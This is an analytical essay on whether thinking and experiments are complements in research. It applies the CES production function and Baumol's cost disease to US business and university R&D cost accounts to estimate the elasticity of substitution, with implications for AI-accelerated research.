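# Rising experimental cost shares as a sign that thinking and experiments are complements in research

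## How budget shares can show whether thinking and experiments are complements

Research requires both thinking and collecting data. Thinking includes forming ideas, designing studies, writing code, analysing results and writing them up. Collecting data, whether from the world or from a test run, takes equipment, materials, facilities, trial patients, computing time and hands-on labour. Economists call two inputs complements if they replace each other poorly and substitutes if they replace each other well.

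The distinction now matters in practice because artificial intelligence (AI) systems do part of the thinking, and the price of their work is falling fast. If more thought can replace experiments, cheap AI could speed research up enormously with existing laboratories. If it can't, research will go roughly as fast as the experiments do. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model how far AI can accelerate its own development, and they name computing for experiments as one possible bottleneck. They also say that how AI companies divide their research spending between people, data, experiments and AI reasoning is among the biggest unknowns in the subject.

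When one of two complements gets cheaper, buyers do not buy enough extra of it to keep their spending on it from falling, so the other input takes a larger share of the budget. If the share of research money going to experiments grows while thinking gets cheaper, that is a sign that the two are complements. If thinking is not getting cheaper, the same growing share can be a sign that they are substitutes.

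### The two inputs in a laboratory

The cognitive input to research is the thinking, whether people or AI systems do it. The experimental input is everything needed to get the data. One job can involve both. A biologist supplies cognitive input when designing an assay and experimental input when pipetting. The experimental share is spending on experimental input divided by total research spending.

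Suppose a laboratory that improves industrial enzymes has $1 million a year. It spends $700,000 on scientists who decide which variants of an enzyme to make and who interpret the results. It spends the other $300,000 on reagents, instruments and the technicians who make and test the variants, so its experimental share is 30 per cent. Now an AI system can do the design work at a tenth of the old price. The laboratory could keep the saving and put the same amount of thought into each test as before. Or it could think much harder about every candidate, discard the doubtful ones before testing, and test fewer of them for each useful enzyme it finds.

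The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how strongly research shifts toward the input that has become relatively cheaper. σ is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs used when their relative price changes by one per cent. The relative price is the price of a unit of experimental input (one tested variant, say) divided by the price of a unit of cognitive input (one hour of design work), so it rises when thinking gets cheaper.

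If σ = 0.5 and the price of tests relative to thought rises by 10 per cent, the laboratory runs about 5 per cent fewer tests per hour of thought. Because each test costs 10 per cent more relative to thought, spending on tests relative to thinking still rises by about 5 per cent. With σ = 1.5, the laboratory cuts its tests per hour of thought by about 15 per cent, and relative spending on tests falls. At σ = 1, the changes in quantity and price cancel, so economists call inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. Complements in this sense can still replace each other somewhat. A laboratory with σ = 0.5 runs fewer experiments per hour of thought when thought gets cheaper, but the reduction is too small to stop the experimental share of spending from rising.

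### From prices to spending

The usual way to make this exact is the CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"), a production formula in which σ stays the same whatever the mix of inputs. Write E for the quantity of experimental input, C for the quantity of cognitive input and Y for the research that comes out:

Y = [a · E^r + (1 − a) · C^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on experiments. When σ = 1, the exponent r is zero and the formula becomes its limiting case, the Cobb–Douglas function E^a · C^(1 − a).

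Let p be the price of a unit of experimental input and w the price of a unit of cognitive input, so the relative price of experimental input is P = p/w. The laboratory aims to produce a given amount of research at the lowest total cost, pE + wC.

1. At the cheapest mix, the last dollar spent on experiments adds as much research as the last dollar spent on thinking. If it did not, the laboratory could move a dollar across and gain. So the ratio of what one more unit of each input adds must equal the ratio of their prices.

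2. Differentiate the CES function. One more unit of experimental input adds a · E^(r − 1) times a factor, and one more unit of cognitive input adds (1 − a) · C^(r − 1) times the same factor, which cancels. Since r − 1 equals −1/σ, the condition in step 1 becomes [a/(1 − a)] · (E/C)^(−1/σ) = P.

3. Solve for the ratio of quantities: E/C = [a/(1 − a)]^σ · P^(−σ). A one per cent rise in P lowers E/C by σ per cent, as the definition requires.

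4. Multiply both sides by P, which turns quantities into spending:

pE/(wC) = k · P^(1 − σ), where k = [a/(1 − a)]^σ

The ratio of spending on experiments to spending on thinking equals a constant times P^(1 − σ), where P is the price of experiments relative to thinking. If σ is below 1, cheaper thinking raises P and therefore the ratio, and the experimental share of the budget approaches one as P rises without limit. If σ is above 1, the share approaches zero as P rises. The ratio doesn't depend on the total budget, because the CES function assumes that doubling both inputs doubles research output. This assumption may well be false. A growing field may need ever larger machines, which would raise its experimental share even if prices stayed the same.

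Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, also start from cost minimisation and use the logarithm of step 3 to study AI companies. The rule holds for any pair of inputs. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) derives the version for AI and labour in a general model of wages, where an expansion of AI lowers labour's share of income if σ between them is above 1, raises it if σ is below 1, and leaves it unchanged if σ is exactly 1.

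### How fast the share approaches one

The laboratory with an experimental share of 30 per cent has a spending ratio of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. If σ is 0.5 and thinking becomes ten times cheaper while the price of experiments stays the same, the ratio rises by a factor of 10^0.5, about 3.16, to 1.36. The experimental share is then 1.36/2.36, or 58 per cent. The other entries below follow in the same way.

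| σ | Thinking 10 times cheaper | 100 times cheaper | 1,000 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution at all) | 81% | 98% | over 99% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 81% | 93% |
| 0.7 | 46% | 63% | 77% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1.5 | 12% | 4% | 1% |

The experimental share of the budget approaches one slowly as thinking gets cheaper. At σ = 0.7, which is well within the range for complements, thinking can become a thousand times cheaper and still take nearly a quarter of the budget. For experiments to reach 90 per cent of the budget, the price of thinking must fall about 440-fold if σ is 0.5 and more than 25,000-fold if σ is 0.7. For 99 per cent, it must fall about 53,000-fold and 76 million-fold respectively. A forecast that budgets will shift almost entirely to experiments within a year or two of cheap AI therefore implicitly assumes that σ is close to zero.

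Only the price of thinking relative to experiments matters. If AI makes thinking a thousand times cheaper while automation makes experiments ten times cheaper, thinking becomes a hundred times cheaper relative to experiments, so the laboratory belongs in the middle column.

The experimental share also indicates how much research a budget can buy. Under the same formula, if a laboratory starts with a share of 30 per cent and thinking becomes free, it can produce at most 3.3 times as much research for its money if σ is 0, about 11 times as much if σ is 0.5, and about 55 times as much if σ is 0.7. There is no limit if σ is 1 or more. At σ = 0.5, the thousandfold price drop raises the share to 93 per cent and lets the laboratory produce nearly ten times as much research for its money, out of a possible eleven. When the share is close to one, further savings on thinking can therefore add little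 more research.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note on whether AI could rapidly improve its own software, calculates how much a fixed amount of computing would limit the speed of AI research, weighting thinking and computing equally. A σ of about 0.7, typical of estimates for manufacturing, would cap progress at about six times its present speed even with unlimited superhuman researchers. The note rejects any cap below ten as implausible, since so many researchers could design far better experiments, run smaller ones and stop bad ones early, and it settles on a σ between about 0.83 and 1. This argument rests on intuition about what abundant thought could do, and its author describes the note as rough. At σ = 0.83, a tenfold fall in the price of thinking raises the experimental share only from 30 to about 39 per cent,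 so inputs can be complements even when the change in budget shares is easy to miss.

### Baumol's stagnant sector

The reasoning goes back to Baumol (1967). *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* divides the economy into a progressive sector, such as manufacturing, where output per hour of work grows steadily, and a stagnant sector, such as teaching and live music, where it hardly grows. A half-hour horn quintet, for example, still takes five players half an hour. Wages in the two sectors have to move together in the long run, or workers would leave the one that fell behind. So the cost of a lesson or a concert, measured in manufactured goods, rises without limit. Economists now call this Baumol's cost disease.

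Baumol worked out two cases of how spending changes as the stagnant sector's relative price rises. If the price elasticity of demand is exactly one (σ = 1 in the terms used above), relative spending on the two sectors stays constant, while the stagnant sector's output shrinks towards nothing relative to the other's. If buyers insist on a fixed ratio of outputs (σ = 0), the stagnant sector eventually absorbs nearly the whole labour force. Real economies seem to fall somewhere between these cases. In *Baumol's Diseases*, Nordhaus (2008) found that technologically stagnant American industries had rising relative prices and falling relative real output from 1948 to 2001, yet their share of the economy grew over the second half of the century. Buyers cut back on what had become more expensive, but not by enough to offset the higher prices. Rising incomes complicate this interpretation, because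 people who get richer may want more education and health care at any price, as Baumol acknowledged.

The cost disease can also work inside a single budget. Baumol gives an example from computing in a later chapter, *Information Technology and the Service Sector*. As hardware prices plummeted during the 1970s, software and other manual work rose from perhaps 20 per cent of computing budgets to some 80 per cent, an estimate he took from Baumol, Blackman and Wolff (1985), *Unbalanced Growth Revisited*. This is the pattern to look for in research, where one input becomes much cheaper, users still need the other, and the other's share of the budget rises. But the estimate is rough and covers only one episode, during which programmers were also finding new uses for computers.

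Baumol classed certain types of research as stagnant, along with teaching and programming, because they are handicraft at their core. That was a natural view when only people could think. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) still held this view when they applied Baumol's cost disease to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They argue that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

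The model behind that theme builds output from many tasks, combined by a CES function with σ below 1. Machines do the automated tasks and people do the rest. Aghion and colleagues show that automating more tasks raises the share of income that goes to machines. But machines also become more plentiful, the goods they make get cheaper, and with σ below 1 spending on those goods falls, which lowers that share. In one of their simulations, the fraction of automated tasks climbs towards 100 per cent, yet the machines' share levels off at about a third because the few tasks left to people are indispensable and expensive. They apply the same function to research, where the tasks include analysing data, solving mathematical problems, sequencing genomes and carrying out experiments. With σ below 1, the scarcest input limits the pace of research, and in their model that input is researchers.

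The hypothesis about experiments reverses that assignment, putting thinking in the progressive sector, because AI does it, and experiments in the stagnant one. The mathematics allows either assignment, so choosing between them takes evidence about which price is falling. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, argue for the new assignment across the whole economy. They separate "intelligence" tasks, which people or AI can do without a body, from physical ones, and argue that robots improve far more slowly than software. Better teaching materials help a school, but a teacher still has to deliver them in a classroom. Better controllers raise a factory's throughput only until it reaches mechanical limits. The returns to intelligence therefore saturate in their model. That result follows from σ being below 1, but they borrowed their figure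 for σ from labour and capital in manufacturing and did not measure it between intelligence and physical work.

### Which input became cheaper

A change in the experimental share means nothing until it has a price change next to it. The formula allows four combinations.

| | Experimental share rises | Experimental share falls |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking became relatively cheaper | Complements (σ below 1) | Substitutes (σ above 1) |
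| Experiments became relatively cheaper | Substitutes (σ above 1) | Complements (σ below 1) |

If a field's experimental share of costs rises from 30 to 40 per cent in ten years, thinking and experiments could be either complements or substitutes, depending on which got cheaper. If thinking got cheaper, researchers did not use enough extra thinking to keep spending on it from shrinking relative to spending on experiments, so the two are complements. If experiments got cheaper instead, laboratories must have bought so many more that spending on them rose relative to spending on thinking even though each one cost less, so the two are substitutes.

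The second story fits most of the history of research, in which machines have done little of the thinking while technology has made many measurements and nearly all computing cheaper. Whitfill and Wu find that between 2014 and 2024 the price of computing fell dramatically relative to the wages of AI researchers. A rise in spending on computing over that decade therefore appears to be a sign of substitution. Anyone who concluded that experiments were the bottleneck just because research was getting more equipment-heavy would have used the wrong row of the table.

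### Reading σ off a budget

The spending formula also runs backwards. Take logarithms and compare two dates, and the constant k drops out:

σ = 1 − (change in the log of the spending ratio) ÷ (change in the log of the relative price)

In the imaginary field whose experimental share rose from 30 to 40 per cent, the spending ratio rose from 0.43 to 0.67. That is a factor of 1.56, which has a natural logarithm of 0.44. If the relative price of experiments doubled over the same period (a logarithm of 0.69), then σ = 1 − 0.44/0.69, or about 0.36. If the relative price halved, the denominator is negative and σ is about 1.64.

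If the relative price had risen by only 10 per cent, the same arithmetic would give σ = −3.6, which is impossible because σ cannot be negative. Such a result means that something other than the price moved the share. The method is also less reliable when the relative price hardly changes, because the formula then divides by a number near zero and small errors in the accounts produce large errors in σ. Estimates are more reliable when the price has moved by a factor of ten or a hundred.

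The formula assumes that σ is constant, which may not be true. The Forethought note points out that most studies of labour and capital look at short periods, in which the ratio of the two inputs varies by about a factor of two, and that studies of longer periods tend to find a higher σ. People who suddenly have plenty of one input need time to invent ways of using it well, so a laboratory may show a low σ in the first year of cheap AI and a higher one in the fifth. The right-hand column of the table of shares, where the price changes a thousandfold, is far outside the range that such studies have tested. σ can also fall, because once a laboratory has replaced all the experiments that thought can easily replace, the remaining ones may be harder to replace.

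### What blocks the inference

A deeper difficulty concerns productivity. Prices in the accounts are prices per hour, per machine or per unit of computing. The CES function needs prices per unit of useful work, and technical change can make an hour of thought or a day on an instrument do more useful work than before. Let g be the productivity of a unit of cognitive input divided by the productivity of a unit of experimental input. The spending formula becomes

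pE/(wC) = k · (P · g)^(1 − σ)

and nobody observes g. Say the relative price rises tenfold and the spending ratio doubles, which takes the experimental share from 30 to 46 per cent. If g stayed the same, σ is 0.7. If an hour of thought also became ten times as productive compared with a unit of experiment, the true relative price rose a hundredfold and σ is 0.85. And if experiments became a hundred times as productive compared with thought, the true relative price actually fell, and σ is 1.3. The same two numbers from the accounts fit complements and substitutes equally well.

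Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved the general version of this in *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change* (1978). No one can work out both σ and how much technical change favours one input from a single economy's prices, quantities and output, however long the record, without first assuming something about the technology.

Economists have tried to supply the missing assumption, usually by supposing that the productivity of each input grows along a smooth path. Stewart and Li, in *Are Factor Biases and Substitution Identifiable?*, tested the best-known method of this kind on Canadian data for labour and capital from 1961 to 2012. Earlier work on American and European data had reported encouraging results, but on the Canadian data several very different solutions fitted about equally well, and the method could not separate substitution from technical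 change. León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2012) had already warned that a wrong assumption about technical progress can substantially bias the estimate of σ. Published estimates vary accordingly. A survey that Stewart and Li cite puts σ between labour and capital at 0.4 to 0.6, while the one Canadian study in that survey found 1.2. These estimates use national accounts, which professional statisticians have compiled for decades, and the data on research budgets are much poorer.

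AI makes the problem worse because an hour of AI reasoning bought this year is better than one bought two years ago. The Forethought note observes that existing estimates of σ cover the effect of adding workers, but not of workers becoming cleverer or thinking faster. In the formula, cleverer thinking is a rise in g. Analysts who leave it out will underestimate how much cheaper thinking has become and, when the share is rising, will estimate σ to be further below 1 than it really is.

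A very large price change makes the inference somewhat safer. If thinking has become a thousand times cheaper relative to experiments and the experimental share has risen, g would have to have moved more than a thousandfold in the opposite direction to change the conclusion from complements to substitutes. A shift that large is sometimes believable, but people who know the field can check whether it happened.

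The derivation also assumes that someone chooses the mix of inputs to keep costs down, but many research budgets are not set this way. If a funder always reserves 30 per cent of its money for equipment, the experimental share stays at 30 per cent whatever happens to prices, and the inversion formula returns σ = 1 because of the funder's rule, not the science. A laboratory with permanent staff and a ten-year lease on its instruments cannot quickly change the quantities it uses, so for a while its spending follows prices one for one and σ looks like zero. In totals for a whole university or country, the experimental share can also rise because money moves from mathematics to physics, even if neither department has changed how it works.

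The last obstacle is deciding what counts as one experiment. An AI company can count its experimental input in units of computing, which have become much cheaper. But researchers who want to know whether an idea will work in the largest current models may need test runs of nearly that size, and the largest models have grown enormously. If a unit of computing becomes ten times cheaper but a useful test run needs a hundred times as many units, the price of an experiment rises tenfold. Spending is the same either way, but the price falls when we count computing and rises when we count experiments, so the choice moves the field from one row of the two-by-two table to the other. Using the same figures for four AI companies, Whitfill and Wu get a σ of about 2.6 when they count computing and about zero when they count experiments close to the size of the largest models.

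They do not claim to know which count is right. Forethought argues against the second, which counts only near-full-size experiments. Over the past ten years, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing, so the number of such experiments anyone could run has dropped sharply. If they had been the true bottleneck, progress in AI algorithms should have slowed, and according to Forethought's note it did not. Better algorithms also let a company run more experiments on the same machines, as long as the experiments don't need to get larger. How much larger they need to get depends on whether researchers can predict the behaviour of a large system from a small one, which can't be determined from a budget.

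## Six decades of research accounts in American companies and universities

The United States government has surveyed companies about their research and development (R&D) since 1953. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) now runs the survey with the Census Bureau. The law requires companies to answer, and the 2023 survey went to 46,000 of them. Since the early 1960s, the survey has also recorded how companies divide their R&D spending among categories such as salaries, materials and the use of equipment.

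Companies now spend a smaller share of their research budgets on equipment and materials than they did twenty years ago. Over the same period, researchers' pay rose faster than general prices, and computing became far cheaper. If thinking became more expensive relative to experiments, and the two are complements, the experimental share would fall in this way. But the cost categories don't match the two inputs well, and the accounts don't provide a reliable estimate of σ.

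### What the cost categories contain

The latest detailed figures, for 2023, are in NCSES's *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey aggregate estimates, by questionnaire reference*. The survey divides spending on research that companies pay for and carry out themselves into ten types of cost. Four of these make up the measured equipment and materials share: equipment that companies write off in the year they buy it, materials and supplies, leases, and depreciation (the yearly charge for equipment and buildings they own). Together they came to 13.1 per cent of spending.

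The true experimental share is probably well above 13.1 percent, because the four lines leave out hands-on labour. Of 2.13 million domestic R&D employees in 2023, 502,000 were technicians, and companies report technicians' salaries in the same line as researchers'. If technicians earned as much as the average R&D employee, counting their salaries as experimental costs would add 12.6 percentage points to the share. If they earned half as much, it would add 6.3. Both estimates are crude, since many researchers run their own experiments and some technicians look after software.

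Another 16.1 per cent of spending falls under royalties, purchased services and "all other costs". The Census Bureau tells companies in its *Question By Question Guidance* to include administration and overheads that clearly relate to R&D, so this remainder probably includes much cognitive as well as experimental input. Cloud computing has no separate line, so a company that rents computers for simulations might report the cost under leases, purchased services or other costs, while a company that owns its computers reports depreciation. If the whole remainder were experimental, and technicians earned average pay, the experimental share would be about 42 per cent. The four measured lines also contain some cognitive input, such as the lease on an office or the depreciation of a laptop.

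Capital spending enters the accounts only as depreciation. In 2023 companies spent $38.0 billion on capital goods for domestic R&D, including $23.5 billion on machinery and equipment, but charged only $26.6 billion of depreciation to the research they performed for themselves and for others. Replacing depreciation with capital spending would raise the measured share for all that research from 13.3 to 14.6 per cent. Depreciation also delays when spending appears in the accounts, which matters more than its effect on the level. If a company buys a $5 million instrument and writes it off over five years, its accounts show $1 million a year, so a sudden increase in spending on laboratory equipment would appear late and spread over several years.

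### Company spending from 2018 to 2023

The 2018 figures below come from NCSES's table *Domestic R&D paid for and performed by the company*, and the 2021 figures come from a later edition of the same table. Unlike these figures, the published 2023 total of $680.8 billion includes $45.3 billion that companies paid to contractors and research partners. Subtracting that amount leaves $635.5 billion, which is comparable with the earlier years.

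| Billions of dollars | 2018 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensed equipment | 6.9 | 8.6 | 11.1 |
| Materials and supplies | 24.6 | 32.9 | 36.9 |
| Leases | 6.8 | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Depreciation | 14.8 | 18.4 | 24.1 |
| **Equipment and materials, sum** | 53.1 | 67.7 | 83.1 |
| Salaries, benefits and temporary staff | 228.4 | 311.7 | 366.8 |
| Stock-based pay | 28.2 | 60.5 | 83.3 |
| Royalties, purchased services and other | 68.1 | 87.9 | 102.3 |
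| **Total** | 377.8 | 527.8 | 635.5 |
| Equipment and materials share | 14.0% | 12.8% | 13.1% |
| Labour share, including stock-based pay | 67.9% | 70.5% | 70.8% |
| Stock-based pay as a share of the total | 7.5% | 11.5% | 13.1% |
| Equipment and materials share without stock-based pay | 15.2% | 14.5% | 15.0% |

The equipment and materials share fell by about one percentage point between 2018 and 2023. Nearly all of the fall came from stock-based pay, which almost tripled while salaries and benefits rose by 60 per cent. The recorded value of stock-based pay depends heavily on share prices, so it can rise without engineers doing more thinking. Without stock-based pay in the total, the share was about 15 per cent in both years.

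There is a case for leaving stock compensation in, though, because a company choosing between another engineer and another machine has to count the stock as part of the engineer's cost. On that view, thinking became considerably more expensive after 2018, and the fall in the equipment share could be a real response to that change. Including the stock leads to a quite different value of σ than excluding it.

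The small recovery between 2021 and 2023 came from equipment, leases and depreciation, which together rose from 6.6 to 7.3 per cent of spending, while materials fell from 6.2 to 5.8 per cent. Early purchases of AI computing would produce roughly this pattern. But NCSES warns that in 2023 some companies stopped reporting spending that had never met the survey's definition of R&D. If they removed $12 billion, all of it pay, that correction alone would have raised the share from 12.8 to 13.1 per cent.

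Including the research that companies carry out for government and other customers makes little difference to the equipment and materials share. With that research included, the share was 13.5 per cent in 2020, according to NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for by the company and others*, 13.0 per cent in 2022, according to the 2022 edition, and 13.3 per cent in 2023.

### Industries and the mix between them

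Some of the movement in the national experimental cost share comes from changes in the mix of industries rather than in how anyone does research. Software companies need little equipment, so when they grow faster than manufacturers, the national share falls even if every company divides its research budget as before. By 2023 software accounted for about 45 per cent of the research that companies paid for and performed.

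Between 2018 and 2021, the equipment and materials share barely changed in manufacturing, going from 16.9 to 16.7 per cent, but fell from 9.4 to 8.2 per cent outside it. Companies outside manufacturing also grew from 38 to 45 per cent of all spending. This shift accounts for about half of the 1.2-point decline in the national equipment and materials share, and the fall in that share outside manufacturing accounts for nearly all the rest.

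Most of that second half comes from one group of companies, labelled "other information" in the survey, which includes web search and internet publishing. Its equipment and materials share fell from about 15 to 8 per cent in three years, while salaries and stock-based pay both roughly doubled. Without this group, the national share would have fallen from 13.9 to 13.5 per cent. A hiring boom on top of existing data centres, or a change in how a few very large companies book their leases, seems more likely than internet research coming to need half as much equipment per dollar so quickly.

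Three industries with very different research show how little the national average describes:

- Software publishers spent 4.3 per cent on equipment and materials in 2018 and 4.7 per cent in 2021.
- For semiconductors and other electronic components, the share fell from 16.5 to 15.2 per cent. Stock-based pay in this industry nearly quadrupled, and without it the share was 17.2 and then 17.0 per cent.
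- In scientific research services, whose companies do research as their business, the share rose from 16.7 to 21.5 per cent.

The last of these rises deserves some suspicion. The comparison leaves out work for clients, which is most of what these companies do. The work they paid for themselves grew from only $2.4 billion to $6.1 billion. With client work included, their share still rose, from 17.1 per cent in 2020 to 19.5 per cent in 2022, but NCSES estimated more than half of the 2022 total because companies left the questions blank or did not reply. The rise could also come from clients sending out more laboratory work and keeping the analysis in-house.

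### Cost records since 1962

The *Industrial Research and Development Information System*, an archive of the National Science Foundation (NSF), lists tables of research spending by type of cost going back to 1962. The tables appear almost every year until 1977 and mostly every other year after that. The archive also lists one combined series for 1962 to 1998. The earliest tables cover only "a selected number of companies".

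The data for these years contain many breaks. NSF warns in *Research and Development in Industry* (2006) that a new sample design in 1988 and annual sampling from 1992 each made later figures incomparable with earlier ones. The survey switched to a new industry classification in 1999 and dropped federally funded research centres from its totals in 2001. It stopped covering companies with fewer than ten employees in 2017 and those with less than $50,000 of R&D in 2018, although these last two changes hardly affect total spending.

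The research itself also changed. The federal government paid for 56 per cent of the R&D that industry performed in 1962, 9 per cent in 2002 and 4 per cent in 2023. Much of the early federal money went into aircraft and missiles, where prototype materials were expensive. In 2002 materials still made up 16.5 per cent of research costs in aerospace, against 3.5 per cent in software. So even a consistent series from 1962 would mostly reflect the shift from one kind of research to another. Separating that shift from the effect of prices requires figures by industry, and the new classification interrupts those in 1999.

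A comparison between 2002 and 2022 avoids the oldest of these problems. The 2002 survey had only five types of cost (wages, benefits, materials and supplies, depreciation, and other costs), so only materials and depreciation can be matched with later years. The 2022 total has to exclude stock-based pay, because American accounting rules did not require companies to expense most stock options until the mid-2000s. Some companies may also have counted small equipment as materials in 2002, so the last column below adds expensed equipment to the 2022 figure.

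| Materials and depreciation as a share of research costs | 2002 | 2022 | 2022, with expensed equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All industries | 15.9% | 11.0% | 12.8% |
| Software publishers | 8.8% | 4.1% | 5.3% |
| Semiconductors and other components | 15.9% | 16.7% | 17.1% |
| Scientific research services | 21.1% | 16.0% | 17.5% |
| Pharmaceuticals | 17.8% | 13.6% | 14.5% |

The share fell by three to five percentage points across all industries, and salaries and benefits grew from 53 to 60 per cent of the same total. Semiconductors are the exception. The industry figures are less precise than the national one because many of the 2002 entries are estimates that fill in for companies' missing answers. The method of assigning companies to industries also changed in between. NSF's *Research and Development in Industry* (2008) explains that the old method, based on payroll, had classified some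 drug and computer manufacturers as wholesalers because so many of their staff worked in sales. From 2004 officials reassigned them by hand.

In software, most of the fall was in depreciation, which went from 5.3 to 1.6 per cent of costs. That fits a move from owned servers to rented ones, whose cost is recorded under other categories. If so, software research may use as much computing per dollar as before. This does not explain the fall across the whole economy, where depreciation fell only from 4.3 to 3.6 per cent and materials accounted for most of the decline.

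Outsourcing could explain some of the missing materials, because the figures leave out work that companies send to others, including contract clinical trials. NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for by others and performed by the company* reports that contractors in scientific research services did $27.1 billion of client-funded work in 2023, and that equipment, materials, leases and depreciation accounted for 18 per cent of it. That is somewhat higher than the 13.1 per cent share for the research companies kept in-house, but adding the whole $45.3 billion of contracted and collaborative research at the higher rate would raise the 2023 share only to 13.4 per cent.

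### University accounts

The main record for universities is NSF's Higher Education Research and Development Survey, which has its own spending categories: salaries and benefits, software purchases, capitalised equipment, money passed on to other institutions, other direct costs, and indirect costs such as buildings, utilities and administration. Equipment has been a single-digit percentage of university research spending for decades, and its share is lower now than in the mid-1980s.

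University research could need many experiments despite such a low figure, because equipment spending can appear elsewhere in the accounts. Suppose a university buys a $2 million electron microscope. If a research grant pays for it, the full price counts as equipment in the year of purchase. If the money comes from the university's building budget, it may reach the research accounts only gradually, as part of the overhead rate. If the microscope belongs to a shared facility that charges by the hour, each laboratory's fees count as other direct costs. A field's equipment share would therefore fall if it moved from private instruments to shared ones, even if it did just as many experiments.

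Higher overheads also reduce equipment's share of spending by raising the total. Suppose a grant has $100,000 of direct costs, including $5,000 for equipment. Equipment is 3.6 per cent of total spending with an overhead rate of 40 per cent, but 3.1 per cent with a rate of 60 per cent, although nothing in the laboratory has changed. The extra overhead might pay for fume cupboards and animal housing, which are experimental input, or for grant administration, which doesn't usefully count as either experiments or thinking.

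Hands-on labour is a bigger problem in the university accounts than in those of companies. Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers do much of the bench work, and the same person may both design and run an experiment, but all their pay is recorded as salary. The equipment share is also measured against total university research spending, which rose by 92 per cent between 2010 and 2024, according to SSTI's *Useful Stats*, a series from a non-profit that follows science policy in the American states. Equipment budgets had to nearly double to keep the same share.

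### Wages, equipment and computing prices

The accounts record spending, so prices have to come from elsewhere. For human thinking, we can estimate a rough price from the survey. In 2002 companies spent about $101 billion on wages and benefits for R&D staff and employed the equivalent of 1.06 million full-time scientists and engineers, or about $95,000 for each. In 2023 they spent $388 billion on salaries and benefits, again excluding stock-based pay, and employed the equivalent of 1.30 million full-time researchers, or about $298,000 for each.

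That is a 3.1-fold increase, but the two headcounts may not cover the same people. NCSES notes that the reported number of scientists and engineers dropped unexpectedly when it redesigned the survey in 2008, possibly because the instructions had improved. Dividing the 2023 pay bill by all R&D staff, including technicians and support workers, gives $199,000, a 2.1-fold increase. That is surely too low, because the 2002 count left out most technicians and support workers. By either measure, the cost of employing a researcher rose faster than prices in general, which went up by roughly 60 per cent over the period.

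The usual price series for university and medical research is the Biomedical Research and Development Price Index. The Bureau of Economic Analysis calculates it for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest American funder of biomedical research. It tracks the prices of what NIH money buys, including staff, supplies, equipment and services. Over the long run, it has risen faster than prices in the whole economy. Administrators use it to calculate the budget needed to buy the same amount of research as last year.

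Estimating σ requires the relative price of cognitive and experimental input, but the headline index averages the two prices. Staff pay has a large weight in the index, so a rise may only mean that researchers became more expensive while the prices of equipment and materials stayed the same. Finding the relative price would require splitting the index into staff and everything else, and then separating technicians from the other staff.

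Equipment is harder to price than people because the goods keep changing. A new microscope may cost twice as much as the old one but collect a hundred times as many images, so the price per instrument has doubled while the price per image has fallen 50-fold. Computing is the most extreme case, since its price per operation has fallen almost continuously since the survey began. Whitfill and Wu found that it has also fallen relative to AI researchers' wages. There is no reason to expect a similar decline in the prices of chemicals, laboratory animals or prototype parts.

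Together, these figures suggest that experiments became cheaper relative to human thinking over most of the past sixty years, by a lot where they run on computers and perhaps only slightly elsewhere. AI should have the opposite effect, making thinking cheaper relative to experiments. The historical accounts can therefore be used to test the hypothesis only in reverse, by checking whether the experimental share of costs fell as thinking became relatively more expensive.

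### Estimates of σ from the accounts

Over the five years from 2018, the experimental cost share changed too little to show whether thinking and experiments are complements. The inversion formula uses the ratio of spending on equipment and materials to spending on labour. This ratio fell from 0.207 to 0.185 if stock-based pay is counted as labour, and from 0.232 to 0.227 if it is not. Nobody knows how far the relative price moved, so the table gives results for a 10 per cent fall and a 10 per cent rise.

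| σ implied for 2018 to 2023 | Experiments became 10% cheaper relative to thinking | Experiments became 10% more expensive relative to thinking |
|---|---|---|
| With stock-based pay | −0.08 (impossible) | 2.19 |
| Without stock-based pay | 0.76 | 1.26 |

An assumption about prices and a choice about stock options are enough to produce strong substitutes, mild complements or nonsense.

The change after 2002 was larger. For every dollar of wages and benefits, companies spent 30 cents on materials and depreciation in 2002 and 18 cents in 2022, or 21 cents if expensed equipment is included. If experiments became at all cheaper relative to thinking, this fall implies that σ is below 1. σ is between 0.3 and 0.5 if the relative price halved, and between about 0.8 and 0.85 if it fell to a tenth.

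A halving is towards the high end of what rising pay can explain. If materials and equipment followed general inflation, their price relative to a researcher's pay fell by between a quarter and a half. If it fell by only a quarter, the formula gives a negative σ, so either equipment became cheaper than general inflation implies or something besides prices pushed the ratio down. Outsourcing, the growth of software research and the move to rented computers are obvious candidates.

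Looking at one industry at a time removes some of these influences, but the estimates of σ differ between industries. If the relative price halved, as assumed earlier, σ is about 0.4 to 0.5 for scientific research services and about 1.1 for semiconductors, where spending on materials and depreciation kept pace with wages. For software it is between −0.1 and 0.3, but the main equipment there is computers, and if their relative price fell to a tenth of its earlier level, σ is about 0.7 to 0.8. These differences could be real, since chip designers and programmers may well differ in how easily they can replace a test with thought. They could equally come from applying one assumed price change to wafers, reagents and servers. None of the estimates allows for changes in how much useful work a researcher or an instrument does in an hour, which the accounts leave out.

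This evidence weakly suggests that thinking and experiments are complements, because the share fell while experiments probably became relatively cheaper, and because it fell in several industries as well as in the total. The evidence does little to rule out a σ slightly above 1.

The categories will fit even worse once companies buy much of their thinking from machines. For sixty years it has been roughly safe to count cognitive input as labour. An AI subscription that replaces an analyst is also cognitive input, but a company will record it under purchased services or other costs. If a company that spends $70 million on researchers and $30 million on its laboratory replaces $10 million of salaries with $2 million of AI, its budget falls to $92 million and its true experimental share rises from 30 to 32.6 per cent. But if it runs the AI on its own servers and records the $2 million as depreciation,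 the measured share of equipment and materials rises to 34.8 per cent, and almost half of the apparent shift towards experiments is actually spending on thinking.

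## Drug development and the cost of clinical trials

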